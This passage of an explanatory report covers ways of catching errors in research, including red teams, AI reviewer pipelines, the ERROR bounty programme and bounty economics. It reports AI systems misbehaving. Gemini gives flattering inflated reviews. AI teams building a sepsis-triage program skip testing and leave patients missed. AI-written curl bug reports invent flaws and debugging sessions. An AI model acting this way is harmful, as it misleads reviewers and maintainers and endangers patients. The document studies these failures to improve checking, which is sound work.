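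A checklist turns an absence into a question that a checker has to answer. For an experiment, it could ask where the paper reports each of the following:

- every outcome that the researchers measured, including those without a significant effect;
- the number of participants or runs excluded, and the reason;
- how the researchers calculated the main measure from the raw data;
- any transformation of the data before the analysis;
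- the date of the analysis plan and any later changes to it.

The checker should quote the passage that answers each question, or report that it found none. Running such a list costs little more than an ordinary review. The main drawback is false alarms, as Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) show in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They had 45 scientists assess human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists made 260 comments on weaknesses of the AI reviews, and 37 of these were about a reviewer saying something was missing when the paper contained it. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air quality for not correcting a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation. When a checker reports an omission, a second agent should therefore search the paper and its supplements before an arbiter sees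 the report.

The evidence for a checklist is indirect. Detailed instructions raised recall for most models in the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues, but nobody has tested whether a checklist would expose the seven omissions in Litvak's papers. A checklist also covers only what its writers thought to include. It is still the first remedy to try, because it takes little effort and targets the only errors that every system in Litvak's test missed.

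### Having people check a sample

When the producer and the checkers make the same error, no one objects, so a laboratory that sends only disputed findings to people will miss it. People also need to check a random sample of the work that every checker passed.

This remedy takes the most time. The scientists recruited by Kim, Yoon and colleagues spent 469 hours on 109 assessments, or 4.3 hours each, and they only had to judge criticisms others had already made. Gusev and Bernal Neira allow three working days to review a paper, so checking 30 papers would take 90 working days. Sampling individual claims takes less time but may miss errors in a study's overall design.

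There is good evidence that people add something different from AI reviewers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues measured how often two reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper. Comments matched in 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers, but only 3% of the pairs from two people. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the AI reviewers could make at most five comments each and people often made more. Measured another way, one AI reviewer raised 27% of a person's criticisms, about the same as another person (26%). Three AI reviewers together raised 46%, compared with the roughly 61% expected if they had overlapped only by chance.

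Human reviewers share blind spots too. None of the ten reviewers and advisers who evaluated the 2019 theory paper seemed to have read its proof. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.17, much lower than for his models. But his main tests treated the majority human answer as correct, so an error that most people make would not be counted as an error. People may therefore be less independent than these figures suggest.

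People from the same field may also share its customs. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. An expert dismissed the criticism because CERN keeps such information internal and journals do not expect it. The expert was right about normal practice, but outsiders still could not reproduce the result. A sample should therefore go to at least one person who knows the field and, where possible, one from a neighbouring field who knows the methods.

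A laboratory can also use a human-checked sample to measure the correlation between its own checkers' misses. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to choose between ways of combining votes. Suppose people have confirmed 100 errors, and checkers A and B each miss 20 of them, including 11 that both miss. The correlation is (0.11 − 0.2²) / (0.2 × 0.8), or about 0.44, with a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.2. The laboratory should also read the 11 errors that both missed. If most are of one kind, such as omissions or misused statistical tests, a specific check for that kind will probably help more than a third general-purpose checker.

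## Running a red team on a manuscript before release

A red team examines a study while its authors can still change it. In a 2020 trial, five paid critics attacked one psychology manuscript. This trial is the best model because the organisers published the rules, costs and results. Developers now build similar checks into systems of research agents, using AI critics that cost little but behave differently from people.

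### The Red Team Challenge

The psychologist Daniël Lakens argued in *Nature* that researchers should invite outsiders to criticise each phase of a project and perhaps pay them for each error they find, according to Cursor, a news site at Eindhoven University of Technology. Nicholas Coles and three co-authors, who had a manuscript ready to submit to a journal, then offered it for a trial.

*The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020) describes how the organisers drew five critics at random from 22 volunteers, one for each of five areas: research on emotion, study design, statistics, computational reproducibility, and a "wildcard" category for other skills. Each critic received $200 and had three weeks to look for errors, with full access to the materials, data and code. The organisers did not offer authorship, because a critic who stood to gain a publication would have a reason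 to avoid making the paper unpublishable.

In their call for volunteers, quoted in the blog post *Get your research project reviewed by The Red Team*, the organisers also promised to donate $100 to charity for every new "critical problem", up to $2,000 in total. They admitted that "critical" is subjective and left the decision to a neutral arbiter, Ruben Arslan. Arslan already paid people who found mistakes in his own papers, and he says Coles chose him partly because he had been sceptical of Coles's research plans at a conference. The organisers also promised to publish a summary of the criticism, the authors' replies, the amount each critic raised and the names of critics who agreed to be named.

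The critics filed 107 reports. Arslan read them and the authors' responses, and accepted 18 separate issues (the organisers' account also gives the number as 19). He valued major issues, which might invalidate the study's inferences, at $100, minor problems with reproducing the computations at $20, and other easily fixed problems at $10. The donations came to $660. Five issues were major, so if there were 18, three were worth $20 and ten were worth $10. At the flat rate in the call, 18 issues would have cost $1,800.

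Two of the major issues were previously unknown limitations of a key manipulation, the procedure meant to change what participants experienced. The others were an inadequate power analysis (the calculation of how many participants a study needs), a misreported statistical test in the supplement, and missing information about the sample. Coles and his co-authors postponed submission and began a new study to address some of the criticism.

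Fees and donations came to $1,660, or about $92 for each accepted issue and $332 for each major one. This leaves out the time the authors and the arbiter spent on the reports, of which there were about six for every issue that Arslan accepted. The other 89 reports were not necessarily wrong, since duplicates did not count.

Lakens and Tiokhin firmly conclude only that a red team "can be done". They had one manuscript and no comparison with ordinary peer review. Nobody had planted errors in the manuscript, so we don't know what share of its errors the team found. They think the study would have been much better if the critics had raised these issues before it began. That is plausible for the two limitations of the manipulation, which could not have been fixed by rewriting the paper.

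One of the critics, Lubiana (2020), was a doctoral student in bioinformatics who had never reviewed a paper. He writes in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 4)* that he concentrated on the code because he knew no psychology. He thought it was better than most code he had seen in biology, but "I was being paid to review it, so I had to find something". Most of his 11 reports suggested ways to make the code easier to read and check, and Arslan judged one of them major. The median number of reports per critic was also 11, so the three critics who filed least filed at most 33 of the 107 reports between them, and the other two filed at least 74. With so few critics, the amount of criticism an author receives depends heavily on who is on the team.

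### The Red Team Market

The organisers turned the trial into a paid service, the Red Team Market. According to ASAPbio's *Red Team Market*, an entry in a directory of review services, a client named an aim and a budget, and the service found critics with the right expertise, price and availability. The critics signed a contract and a confidentiality agreement. They could assess a research plan, a manuscript or a published paper. The service checked their comments for professionalism and wrote a final report.

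Leo Tiokhin stopped running the service in 2022. He told Hobma and Gaillard, in *JOTE in Conversation*, that he had left academia for a demanding job in data science consulting and that nobody else could take over. The service had made some profit, but not enough to hire anyone even part-time. Its quality control and funding scheme also needed work. Tiokhin says the idea itself was sound, and he had been talking to journals about extra reviews of controversial papers and random audits. But according to ASAPbio, the service reviewed between one and ten works, so it never showed that enough clients would pay for independent criticism to support an employee.

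### Choices in setting up a red team

A red team that sees only the manuscript can correct the analysis and the claims, but it must see the plan to prevent a bad measurement. Lakens and Tiokhin would ideally have had a red team from the start, but its work would then have lasted as long as the whole study. Bringing the team in twice, once for the plan and once for the draft, takes less time.

The random draw stopped Coles from choosing friendly critics, and the five categories ensured that someone looked at the code. A reader of the blog post that publicised the call warned of the opposite problem, that managers sometimes recruit loyal experts as a "red team" to discredit a finding they dislike. Drawing members at random from a pool that both the producer and the client accept protects against both friendly and hostile selection.

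**Fixed fee or payment per problem.** A fixed fee pays people for looking, even if they find nothing. Arslan pointed out that the organisers of a red team also know how many people have looked, whereas someone who offers a bounty probably hears only from those who find errors. The critics told the organisers that the donations did little to motivate them and that they were happy to do the work for decent pay. But another reader worried that a $200 fee would put off experts who might have helped for nothing, because they would compare it with their consulting rates.

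If authors decide which criticisms count, they can reject the inconvenient ones. Using an outside arbiter takes time, especially if the rules are vague. In his own *Bug Bounty Program*, Arslan pays less for faults that are hard to establish objectively, to avoid long arguments. A red team can also avoid such arguments by defining severity before the critics start.

Publishing the red team's reports makes it harder for the authors to ignore a serious criticism and lets readers judge the arbiter's decisions. The Red Team Market kept its clients' work confidential, which suits unpublished plans but lets a client hide an unfavorable report. The two sides can agree beforehand to keep the reports private until the paper appears and then release them with the replies.

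### A reviewer that reruns the study

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system that uses criticism at both of these stages. Each run has five steps.

1. The research agent, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, writes about 15 candidate questions and sends its top five to a critic, GPT-6-Astra, without revealing its ranking.
2. The critic replies once. The research agent decides which points to adopt and chooses a question.
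3. The agent carries out the study and writes a draft. It has to save its plans before running the experiments, and to supply a program that regenerates every reported number.
4. A reviewer from another company's model family, Claude Opus 5.5, receives a copy of the draft and the run record. It runs the program, checks that the plans came before the results, searches for earlier work and writes numbered findings.
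5. The research agent has two hours to respond and submit a final version.

Fujimura reports five consecutive runs, all on social or environmental questions with public data. The critic made 119 points in total, at about $2 per run, and the research agent adopted 89 at least in part. The agent kept its question in every run, but the criticism always changed how it measured or compared things. In a study of Swiss crops, for example, the agent had planned to calibrate and test its method on the same computer-classified map. It switched to farmers' declarations because errors in the map would have affected both steps.

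The reviewer reproduced the reported numbers in all five drafts but raised 40 findings: one critical, 25 moderate and 14 minor. The main ones concerned interpretation. The critical finding was in a study of whether numerical summaries of satellite images help match wetlands with similar water patterns. As a control, the agent had scrambled the summaries, and the scrambled versions changed the results about as much as the real ones. The abstract still presented the improvement without applying a rule the agent had written for such cases before seeing the results. After the review, the paper stated that it had not established that the satellite data caused an improvement.

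Together the reviews took a little over three hours, compared with about 49 hours of active work on the drafts. The reviewer reran the agent's code instead of writing its own, so an error in the code could have survived. Fujimura also did not run the system without a reviewer, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The research agent accepted 29 of the reviewer's findings in full and 11 in part, and rejected none. All 40 may have been justified, but the agent may also have deferred to the reviewer, and no arbiter judged the findings independently. Nobody reviewed the final versions, so a revision could have introduced an error that went unnoticed.

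### Returning errors to the agent that made them

A single review at the end finds errors after other parts of the paper have come to depend on them. In *ScientistCrew*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) present a system that writes papers from completed studies and checks the work at each step. Its 30 agents specialise in tasks such as statistics, citations and figures. Each agent passes on a file in a fixed format, such as a short program that recalculates a number from the raw results. Ordinary software checks the file and, if the file fails, returns it with the reason to the agent that wrote it. That agent can try to repair it up to twice, and the next stage starts only when the file passes. Other agents judge what software cannot, such as whether a cited paper supports a sentence.

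In five runs, the checks stopped 85 errors and raised eight false alarms. The largest group of errors concerned layout, such as figure text too small to read, so the total is a poor measure of how much the science improved. Nguyen and Bagci also planted five wrong citations and six exaggerated claims in one paper. The agents that audit citations and claims flagged all 11 in each of three repetitions. They raised no false alarms on the untouched citations and two on the untouched claims.

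Two people checked five papers line by line, two written by ScientistCrew and three by a single agent. They found one wrong number out of 618, in a single agent's paper. Most of the remaining errors were claims that went beyond the study. In one paper, ScientistCrew wrote that mislabelled data lower the accuracy of "linear classifiers", although it had tested only one kind, logistic regression.

ScientistCrew's claim auditor passed a sentence of this sort because it matched the sentence to a narrower claim, about logistic regression, in a ledger of claims that the data supported. When Nguyen and Bagci ran the same auditor on the finished paper without the ledger, it flagged the sentence. This is only one case, but it supports giving at least one checker the paper without the producer's summary of what the evidence shows.

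Nguyen and Bagci then required the ledger to list what the study had not tested. With these limits listed, the auditor caught four of the five exaggerated sentences that people had found, up from three. They wrote the new rules after seeing those five sentences, so the improvement may not carry over to other papers.

In the two studies for which both systems produced a paper, ScientistCrew and the single agent each averaged 1.5 errors per paper. ScientistCrew generated about ninety times as much text. Four papers are too few to show that the systems are equally accurate, but anyone considering so many checks should first compare them with one agent and a good final review.

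### AI and human reviewers at Agents4Science 2025

Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025 for papers with AI first authors, provided an early comparison of AI and human reviewers. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, had three models score 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers with the highest average scores, without seeing the AI reviews.

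| Reviewer | Average score, all 253 papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but the paper's human reviewer suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments or reported only the favourable ones. The AI reviewers did catch some concrete errors, such as inconsistencies in one paper about which genes were its main finding.

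The comparison covers only papers that the models had rated highly, so it cannot show whether they rejected good ones. It also measures agreement on a score, not the ability to find errors. All three models are now well out of date, but their inflated scores are still a good reason to ask a red team for specific faults instead of a score.

### Who is responsible in a team of agents

Adding reviewers can fail if each agent leaves the overall result to the others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this with Claude models on software and consulting tasks. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible with the data provided, so the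 agents had to choose between safety and cost.

A single agent usually built a safer program than a team of one manager and eight coders running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only one with Sonnet 4.6 and five with Opus 4.1. The teams were less likely to test the complete program, and less likely to repair it when they saw it miss patients.

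Srinivasan and colleagues tried having coders review one another, appointing separate reviewers, and having the manager review all work. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder they were personally responsible for safety did not work either. The best results came from naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements.

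The table shows how much several arrangements improved on the ordinary team, averaged over five models. The second task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
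| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The lead alone made a large difference on sepsis but almost none on the recommender. Differences in testing, noticing harm and attempting repairs statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams on sepsis, but 16% on the recommender. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the sepsis result well and the recommender result poorly.

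None of these tasks was research, and a trade-off between safety and cost is different from an error in a paper. Still, a manuscript can fail in a similar way if one agent checks the statistics, another checks the citations and neither compares the abstract with the results. One agent should be responsible for the whole manuscript and have the power to stop its release. If that agent also rewrites the paper, another should check the changes.

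### Which lessons carry over from people to agents

Early criticism is at least as useful for agents as for people, and much easier to arrange. A human red team that follows a project from the start has to stay available for months, whereas Fujimura's critic improved the measurements in each study for about $2. Giving each reviewer a separate task also works with agents. Lubiana could contribute without knowing psychology because nobody asked him whether the paper was new or important, and a checking agent can likewise check only the code or the citations.

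Paying a red team buys people's time, but a fee has no such use with agents, whose effort depends on their instructions and computing budget. A prompt that demands a list of problems, however, can act like the pressure Lubiana felt to find something. The prompt should let the agent answer that there are no problems, and a laboratory can test the prompt on papers without errors.

A random draw is also less useful for agents than choosing models whose misses overlap little in tests.

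Cheap critics would have removed one of the Red Team Market's costs, but someone would still have had to judge their reports. At ten minutes each, 107 reports would take an arbiter almost 18 hours.

The arbiter also has to guard against false criticisms. Human authors may resist valid criticism, and the Challenge worked partly because Coles was willing to admit faults. But Fujimura's research agent rejected none of its reviewer's findings, so with agents the greater danger may be that they accept a false criticism and spoil a correct result. The arbiter should rule on serious findings before the agent revises the paper, and a new checker should then check the revised version against the run record.

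## Paying people to find errors in published papers

Some errors get past every check before release and stay in print until somebody happens to notice them. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper that promoted austerity and influenced financial policy in Europe. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student, tried to reproduce the results for a class assignment. He found that a key calculation in their spreadsheet left out 5 of the 20 countries it was meant to include. Correcting this and two other errors weakened the paper's conclusions, although Reinhart and Rogoff maintain that their overall conclusion is sound.

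Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, cites this case in Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* as a reason not to leave finding errors to chance. In February 2024, he launched ERROR (originally short for "Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research") with Ian Hussey and Ruben Arslan, the arbiter in the Red Team Challenge. The programme pays specialists to look for errors in highly cited papers, mostly in psychology.

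The programme has 250,000 Swiss francs (about $289,000) from the university's digitalisation commission and runs until January 2028, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR*. Its founders planned to review 100 papers over four years. They want to find out which errors occur and how often, and whether looking for them systematically costs less than leaving them in the literature.

### How ERROR reviews a paper

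ERROR appoints a reviewer for each paper and pays them a fee even if they find nothing, plus a bonus if they find errors. In a software bounty, anyone can look for flaws, and only those who find one get paid.

1. ERROR chooses a highly cited paper from a respected psychology journal. The founders set out to cover papers published since January 2015, but have also reviewed one from 2014. Authors cannot nominate their own work.
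2. ERROR asks the authors for permission and for their data and code.
3. It looks for a reviewer who has the right technical skills and no conflict of interest. The authors have no say in the choice.
4. The reviewer looks for mistakes in the code, differences between the code and the text, statistics that don't support the conclusions, and inaccurate citations.
5. The authors answer the reviewer's report.
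6. A member of the programme, called the recommender, weighs the report against the reply, decides how severe the errors are, and recommends what the authors should do.
7. ERROR publishes the report, the reply and the recommendation, and pays the reviewer and the authors.

The reviewer earns up to 1,000 francs for the check, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that rises with the severity of the errors. The largest bonuses are for errors that lead to a major correction or a retraction. The authors receive 250 francs for supplying data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

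At the full fee, a review that finds no errors therefore costs 1,500 francs, and one that earns the largest bonus costs 3,750. If reviewers found no errors in any of the 100 papers, the reviews would cost 150,000 francs. The remaining 100,000 would cover the extra cost of the largest bonus for 44 papers, ignoring smaller bonuses and administration. So the budget is large enough for the plan unless serious errors are very common or administration is expensive.

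Paying for errors could tempt people to create them. A reader of *The ERROR project*, a July 2025 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, asked whether an author could plant a mistake and split the bounty with a friend who reports it. The bans on nominating papers and reviewers make this difficult. Elson also replied that the author would have to wait for the paper to become influential, which isn't worth doing for a few thousand francs.

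### Severity and outcomes

ERROR's published decisions use these classes:

| Severity | Meaning | What ERROR asks of the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Small in scope, with no effect on the core conclusions | Acknowledge the errors whenever they discuss the paper |
| Moderate | Many results change, probably only slightly, but the core conclusions stand | Acknowledge the errors and seek a correction from the journal |
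| Major | A core conclusion changes | Acknowledge the errors and seek a correction from the journal |

At least six reviews are public. One found a major error, one found moderate errors and three found only minor ones. The sixth concerns a 2019 paper by Fernbach and colleagues on genetically modified food. Passages from this review, quoted in comments on Gelman's blog, mention probable typos and other issues that an independent attempt to reproduce the results could have prevented.

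The moderate errors were in a 2020 paper by Lades and colleagues on people's moods during the pandemic. According to *Error report for Lades et al. (2020)*, the corrections for multiple testing described in the text were applied only in the supplement. When the article's 42 significant results were also corrected, 11 were no longer significant. The analysis also treated repeated answers from one person as independent, and fixing this changed the significance of one result. Neither problem changed the core conclusions.

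Errors can also be minor because the original study included a safeguard. Joel and colleagues used machine learning to predict romantic attraction. The reviewer, Florian Pargent, objected that their method of estimating accuracy within one sample gave overly optimistic results. But they had also tested their models on an independent sample, and *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)* credits this test with protecting the conclusions. The remaining errors included a count of 38 predictors instead of 40.

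A review can be useful even when the results hold. The code for a 2014 paper by Cikara and colleagues did not run until the reviewer repaired it. The repaired code reproduced the main results, and the authors then promised to post clean data and working code, according to *Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)*.

These outcomes are weak evidence of how common major errors are in psychology. One major error in six papers would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%, even if the papers were a random sample. The sample was not random, because every author agreed to the review and could supply enough material for it. Authors who have lost their data or doubt their results are less likely to agree.

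### Poldrack's check of Wessel's paper

ERROR's first review, published in May 2024, covered a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel, of the University of Iowa. The paper was about a test of self-control in which people respond to one signal and hold back at another. The test measures self-control only if the signal to hold back is fairly rare and the signals follow one another quickly. Wessel's literature review found that about 40% of studies had used unsuitable settings.

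The reviewer, Russell Poldrack of Stanford University, concentrated on that literature review and rechecked 10% of the papers in it. He reported some wrongly copied values, papers that Wessel's search had missed, and a coding mistake in one figure, none of which affected the results. He explains in The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* that he was trying to see whether Wessel had done the work correctly, not to pick apart the design or interpretation as he would in peer review.

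Checking one paper in ten finds, on average, about a tenth of the copying errors, so Wessel had good reason to expect more errors. He had his trainees recheck every paper, and they found more mistakes but also made new ones. Wessel then tried to estimate how many errors were left. The Transmitter gives a 52% chance that he and a trainee had both made the same error without noticing, while Nature gives a 96% chance that at least one error of any kind remained. Both figures could be right because they describe different events.

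A large data set is likely to contain at least one error, even after careful checking. If it has 1,000 copied values and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong after all the checks, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A programme that demanded perfection would therefore fail most papers with data sets like this, which is a good reason to pay authors a bonus even when the reviewer finds minor errors. Wessel told the journal's editor about the mistakes, and the editor decided that they did not need a correction.

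### Lowe's review of Hehman and colleagues

The major error was in a 2018 paper by Hehman and colleagues on killings by American police. They compared regions using the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts, such as a racial group with good or bad words. They wrote in the abstract that, after allowing for the main demographic differences, only the implicit prejudices and stereotypes of white residents were associated with disproportionate killing of Black people.

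Will Lowe, who reviewed the paper, found that it measured "disproportionate" using a difference between two proportions, which does not properly adjust for how many Black people live in a region. Suppose the measure is the Black share of people killed by police minus the Black share of the population. Even if police everywhere killed Black residents at twice the rate of other residents, the measure would vary with the Black share of each region's population.

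- Where 5% of residents are Black, they make up 0.10 / 1.05, or 9.5%, of those killed. The difference is 4.5 percentage points.
- Where 30% of residents are Black, they make up 0.60 / 1.30, or 46%, of those killed. The difference is 16 points.

A Black resident's risk relative to others is the same in both regions, but the measure is more than three times as large in the second. Any attitude more common where more Black people live would then appear to predict disproportionate killing.

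The relationship between racial prejudice and police killings was no longer significant in a model that handled the population share better, but the relationship between police killings and a stereotype linking Black people to weapons remained. *Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)* therefore recommends a correction but does not reject the whole paper.

The decision became public in January 2025, and Hehman announced the error himself. Several researchers praised his response in posts that ERROR shared. One of them recognised the common mistake of trying to control for population by dividing by it. This suggests that the error went unnoticed mainly because nobody with the right statistical knowledge had been asked to look.

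### Why ERROR is short of reviewers

To publish 100 reviews in four years, ERROR needed to finish about one every two weeks. In August 2024 Hussey expected to post three more the following month. By July 2025 ERROR had published only four in total, but it needed about 35 by then to be on schedule. At that pace, it would finish about 11 by January 2028. In April 2026 *Science* reported that the programme could not find enough reviewers and was adding a journal to publish their reviews.

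Authors' refusals are part of the problem, but they don't explain the shortage of reviewers. By August 2024, authors had agreed to reviews of 17 of the 134 selected papers (13%). At that rate, ERROR would have to request permission for about 790 reviews to get it for 100. Most authors did not answer, and some said that the data no longer existed or that the law prevented them from sharing it. But almost a year after ERROR had permission for 17 reviews, it had published four, so something else must have delayed the rest.

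ERROR's fee of 1,000 francs looks reasonable for a junior researcher. Wessel suggested that $1,000 could persuade a postdoctoral researcher earning $58,000 a year to check a paper, and Poldrack agreed that strong enough financial incentives could work. That salary is about $29 an hour for a 2,000-hour year, so ERROR's fee pays for about 40 hours of work. A professor may find it less attractive. ERROR has not reported an experiment with different fees, so nobody knows how many more people would accept for, say, 3,000 francs.

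Qualified reviewers are scarce because they may need more technical knowledge than a paper's authors. Hussey says a reviewer has to know how likely different kinds of error are. He began teaching a master's course on error detection in 2023, and King's College London ran a similar course at a summer school in 2024. However, training more people takes years and does not make the work safer for them.

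Many of the people with the right skills are doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The 1,000 francs is worth most to them, but they also have the most to lose by criticising a senior researcher who might later judge their job application. Authors face a similar risk. Wessel chose a paper he had written alone, partly so that the review could not hurt a former student who did not yet have a permanent job.

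On this evidence, the shortage of reviewers comes mainly from too few qualified people and the risk to their careers, although low pay may contribute. A journal could help by turning reviews into publications that count in job applications. In *Introducing the Journal of Robustness Reports*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025) launched an outlet for re-analyses of published research. But a publication under the reviewer's name does not protect the reviewer from a powerful author, and reviewers might exaggerate errors if a clean result seems less worth publishing.

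### Arslan's bounty on his own work

Before ERROR, Arslan had offered a bounty on his own papers, preprints and blog posts. He set aside €2,500 from a fellowship and invited anyone to report errors, so nobody had to recruit a reviewer or ask for consent. The table gives the prices in his *Bug Bounty Program*. He adjusts them according to where the error appears, and pays more for errors in preprints than in published papers because he can still correct a preprint before publication.

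| Error | Bounty |
|---|---|
| Typo or missing citation | A beer |
| Code that does not run without adjustment, or a coding error that changes a number in the supplement | €10 |
| A result that changes substantially under another reasonable analysis | €20 |
| Coding error that changes a number in the paper but no conclusion | €50 |
| Better statistical method that leads to a different conclusion | €100 |
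| Coding error that changes a conclusion | €200 |
| Coding error that changes the main conclusion in the abstract | €400 |

One person can claim at most five items, and only the first to report an error is paid. Arslan himself judges whether a reported error in his work is real, and he promises to pay within two months or explain why he thinks the report is wrong.

Few people have responded to the bounty. Arslan's public list of errors, *Mistakes*, includes one payment, of €10, for a coding error that Steve Gangestad reported in 2021. Arslan fixed the error in 11 days and gave the money to charity. Arslan himself found the other two errors listed since the bounty began. One of them changed a conclusion in a published paper, which would have earned an outsider €200 at the basic rate.

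Money does not seem to have been the main reason for the one successful report. Gangestad had already found errors in Arslan's 2018 paper and published a critical re-analysis of that research. Arslan also remarks that "stepping on people's toes" brought him more error reports than an anonymous form did. An open bounty may therefore reach mostly people who already have a reason to read the work closely. ERROR's fixed fee gives everyone else a reason, provided they accept the invitation.

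### What an AI checker changes

The University of Bern describes automation as the long-term strategy for making error detection sustainable. AI would remove much of the labour shortage, because an agent can rerun code, repair an old script, count the predictors in a model and look for duplicate participants, all of which ERROR's reviewers did by hand. However, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured near-perfect recall for errors planted in policy evaluations, and nobody has shown that this carries over to natural errors in psychology.

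Someone has to submit an AI agent's error report, and a doctoral student who signs it takes the same career risk as if they had found the error themselves. A programme could avoid this by having an institution submit the reports under its own name.

Checkers can read a published paper and any open data without asking the authors, but they cannot rerun an analysis if the data are private or lost. Elson says ERROR also requires consent so that researchers will tolerate the project. If agents publish thousands of unsolicited error reports, some researchers may be less willing to share the files needed for a good check.

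Confirming an error can also take much longer than finding it. A colleague's question made Arslan wonder about a statistical method, and he then found his latest error with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and a Gemini model. He spent the next three months running simulations and refitting his statistical models. At first the corrected numbers looked substantially different, but much of the gap arose because the new analysis selected data differently. Once he had fixed that, the error turned out to make very little difference. If he had published a correction as soon as he found the error, he would have greatly overstated its severity.

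An AI checker does not make journals act faster. Retraction Watch's *Do PubPeer comments make a difference?* (2026) reports that 20,784 papers had received comments on PubPeer before journals retracted them, and that the median time from first comment to retraction was ten months. These figures leave out papers with serious errors that no journal has retracted.

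## Setting payouts, grading severity and paying for adjudication when error hunting is cheap

ERROR has money for reviews but too few people to do them. By contrast, a bounty open to anyone with an AI agent may well receive more reports than people can judge, because searching for errors costs so little. The organiser has to allow for this when setting the payout, the severity scale and the arbiter's budget.

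### When it pays to file a report

Suppose a bounty pays B for each confirmed error, preparing a report costs c, and a hunter thinks the arbiter will confirm a particular report with probability p. The expected payout is pB, so the hunter gains by filing whenever

p > c / B.

If the payout is $250, a specialist who puts $200 worth of time into a report should file it only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. If an agent prepares the report for $0.50, filing pays at any chance above 0.2%.

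The organiser has a different threshold. Suppose a confirmed error is worth $1,000 to the organiser, perhaps because it prevents a bad decision, which leaves $750 after the $250 payout. Every report, right or wrong, takes an arbiter two hours at $75 an hour, or $150. The organiser therefore gains only if 750 × precision is more than 150, which requires a precision above 20%.

When reports were expensive to prepare, submitting one paid off only if the hunter was surer of it than the organiser needed, so hunters dropped weak reports themselves. When reports are cheap, hunters have no reason to do this, because a report with a 5% chance of being right still earns them $12 on average, while it costs the organiser $112.50.

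A deposit can make the hunter cautious again. If the hunter pays $100 with each report and loses it when the arbiter rejects the report, filing is profitable only when 250p − 100(1 − p) > 0.50, so p must exceed 100.50 / 350, or about 29%. A deposit of $62 would lower the threshold to the organiser's 20%.

These thresholds apply to the weakest report a hunter will file, but average precision depends on every report filed. Suppose an agent finds 1,000 suspected errors. Fifty each have a 90% chance of being real, 150 have a 40% chance and 800 have a 2% chance.

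| Cost of a report | Deposit | Reports filed | Confirmed | Precision | Hunter's gain | Organiser's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | None | 50 | 45 | 90% | $1,250 | $26,250 |
| $0.50 | None | 1,000 | 121 | 12% | $29,750 | −$59,250 |
| $0.50 | $100 | 200 | 105 | 53% | $16,650 | $48,750 |

The organiser's gain in the last row excludes the $9,500 in deposits that hunters lose. With the deposit, the organiser does better when hunting is cheap than when it was expensive, because cheap hunting makes it profitable for hunters to file the 150 reports with a 40% chance of being right. The deposit also deters hunters from filing the 800 weakest suspicions, 16 of which are real errors, but judging all 800 would cost $120,000, or $7,500 per real error.

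The model assumes that hunters know their chances. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that checkers' confidence scores are poorly calibrated, which suggests that many hunters won't, at least at first. An overconfident hunter would lose deposits and eventually become more careful or give up, but until then the organiser would pay $150 to judge each bad report and recover only $100.

### curl and AI-written reports

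Software projects have already had to deal with reports that take little effort to produce. curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, paid for reports of security flaws until January 2026. A few months earlier, it was receiving three or four reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* by its lead developer, Stenberg (2025). Seven experienced maintainers assessed them. Someone usually replied within an hour, but an assessment could take several days and usually involved more than one person.

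By then, many reports came from AI and described flaws that did not exist. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes one whose faulty function, crash and debugging session were all made up. The share of reports that identified a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% to less than 5%, according to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), an article on a Russian Linux site. For each confirmed vulnerability, the maintainers now had to judge more than 20 reports, up from fewer than seven. When the project ended its bounty, it explained in its new policy that payments gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

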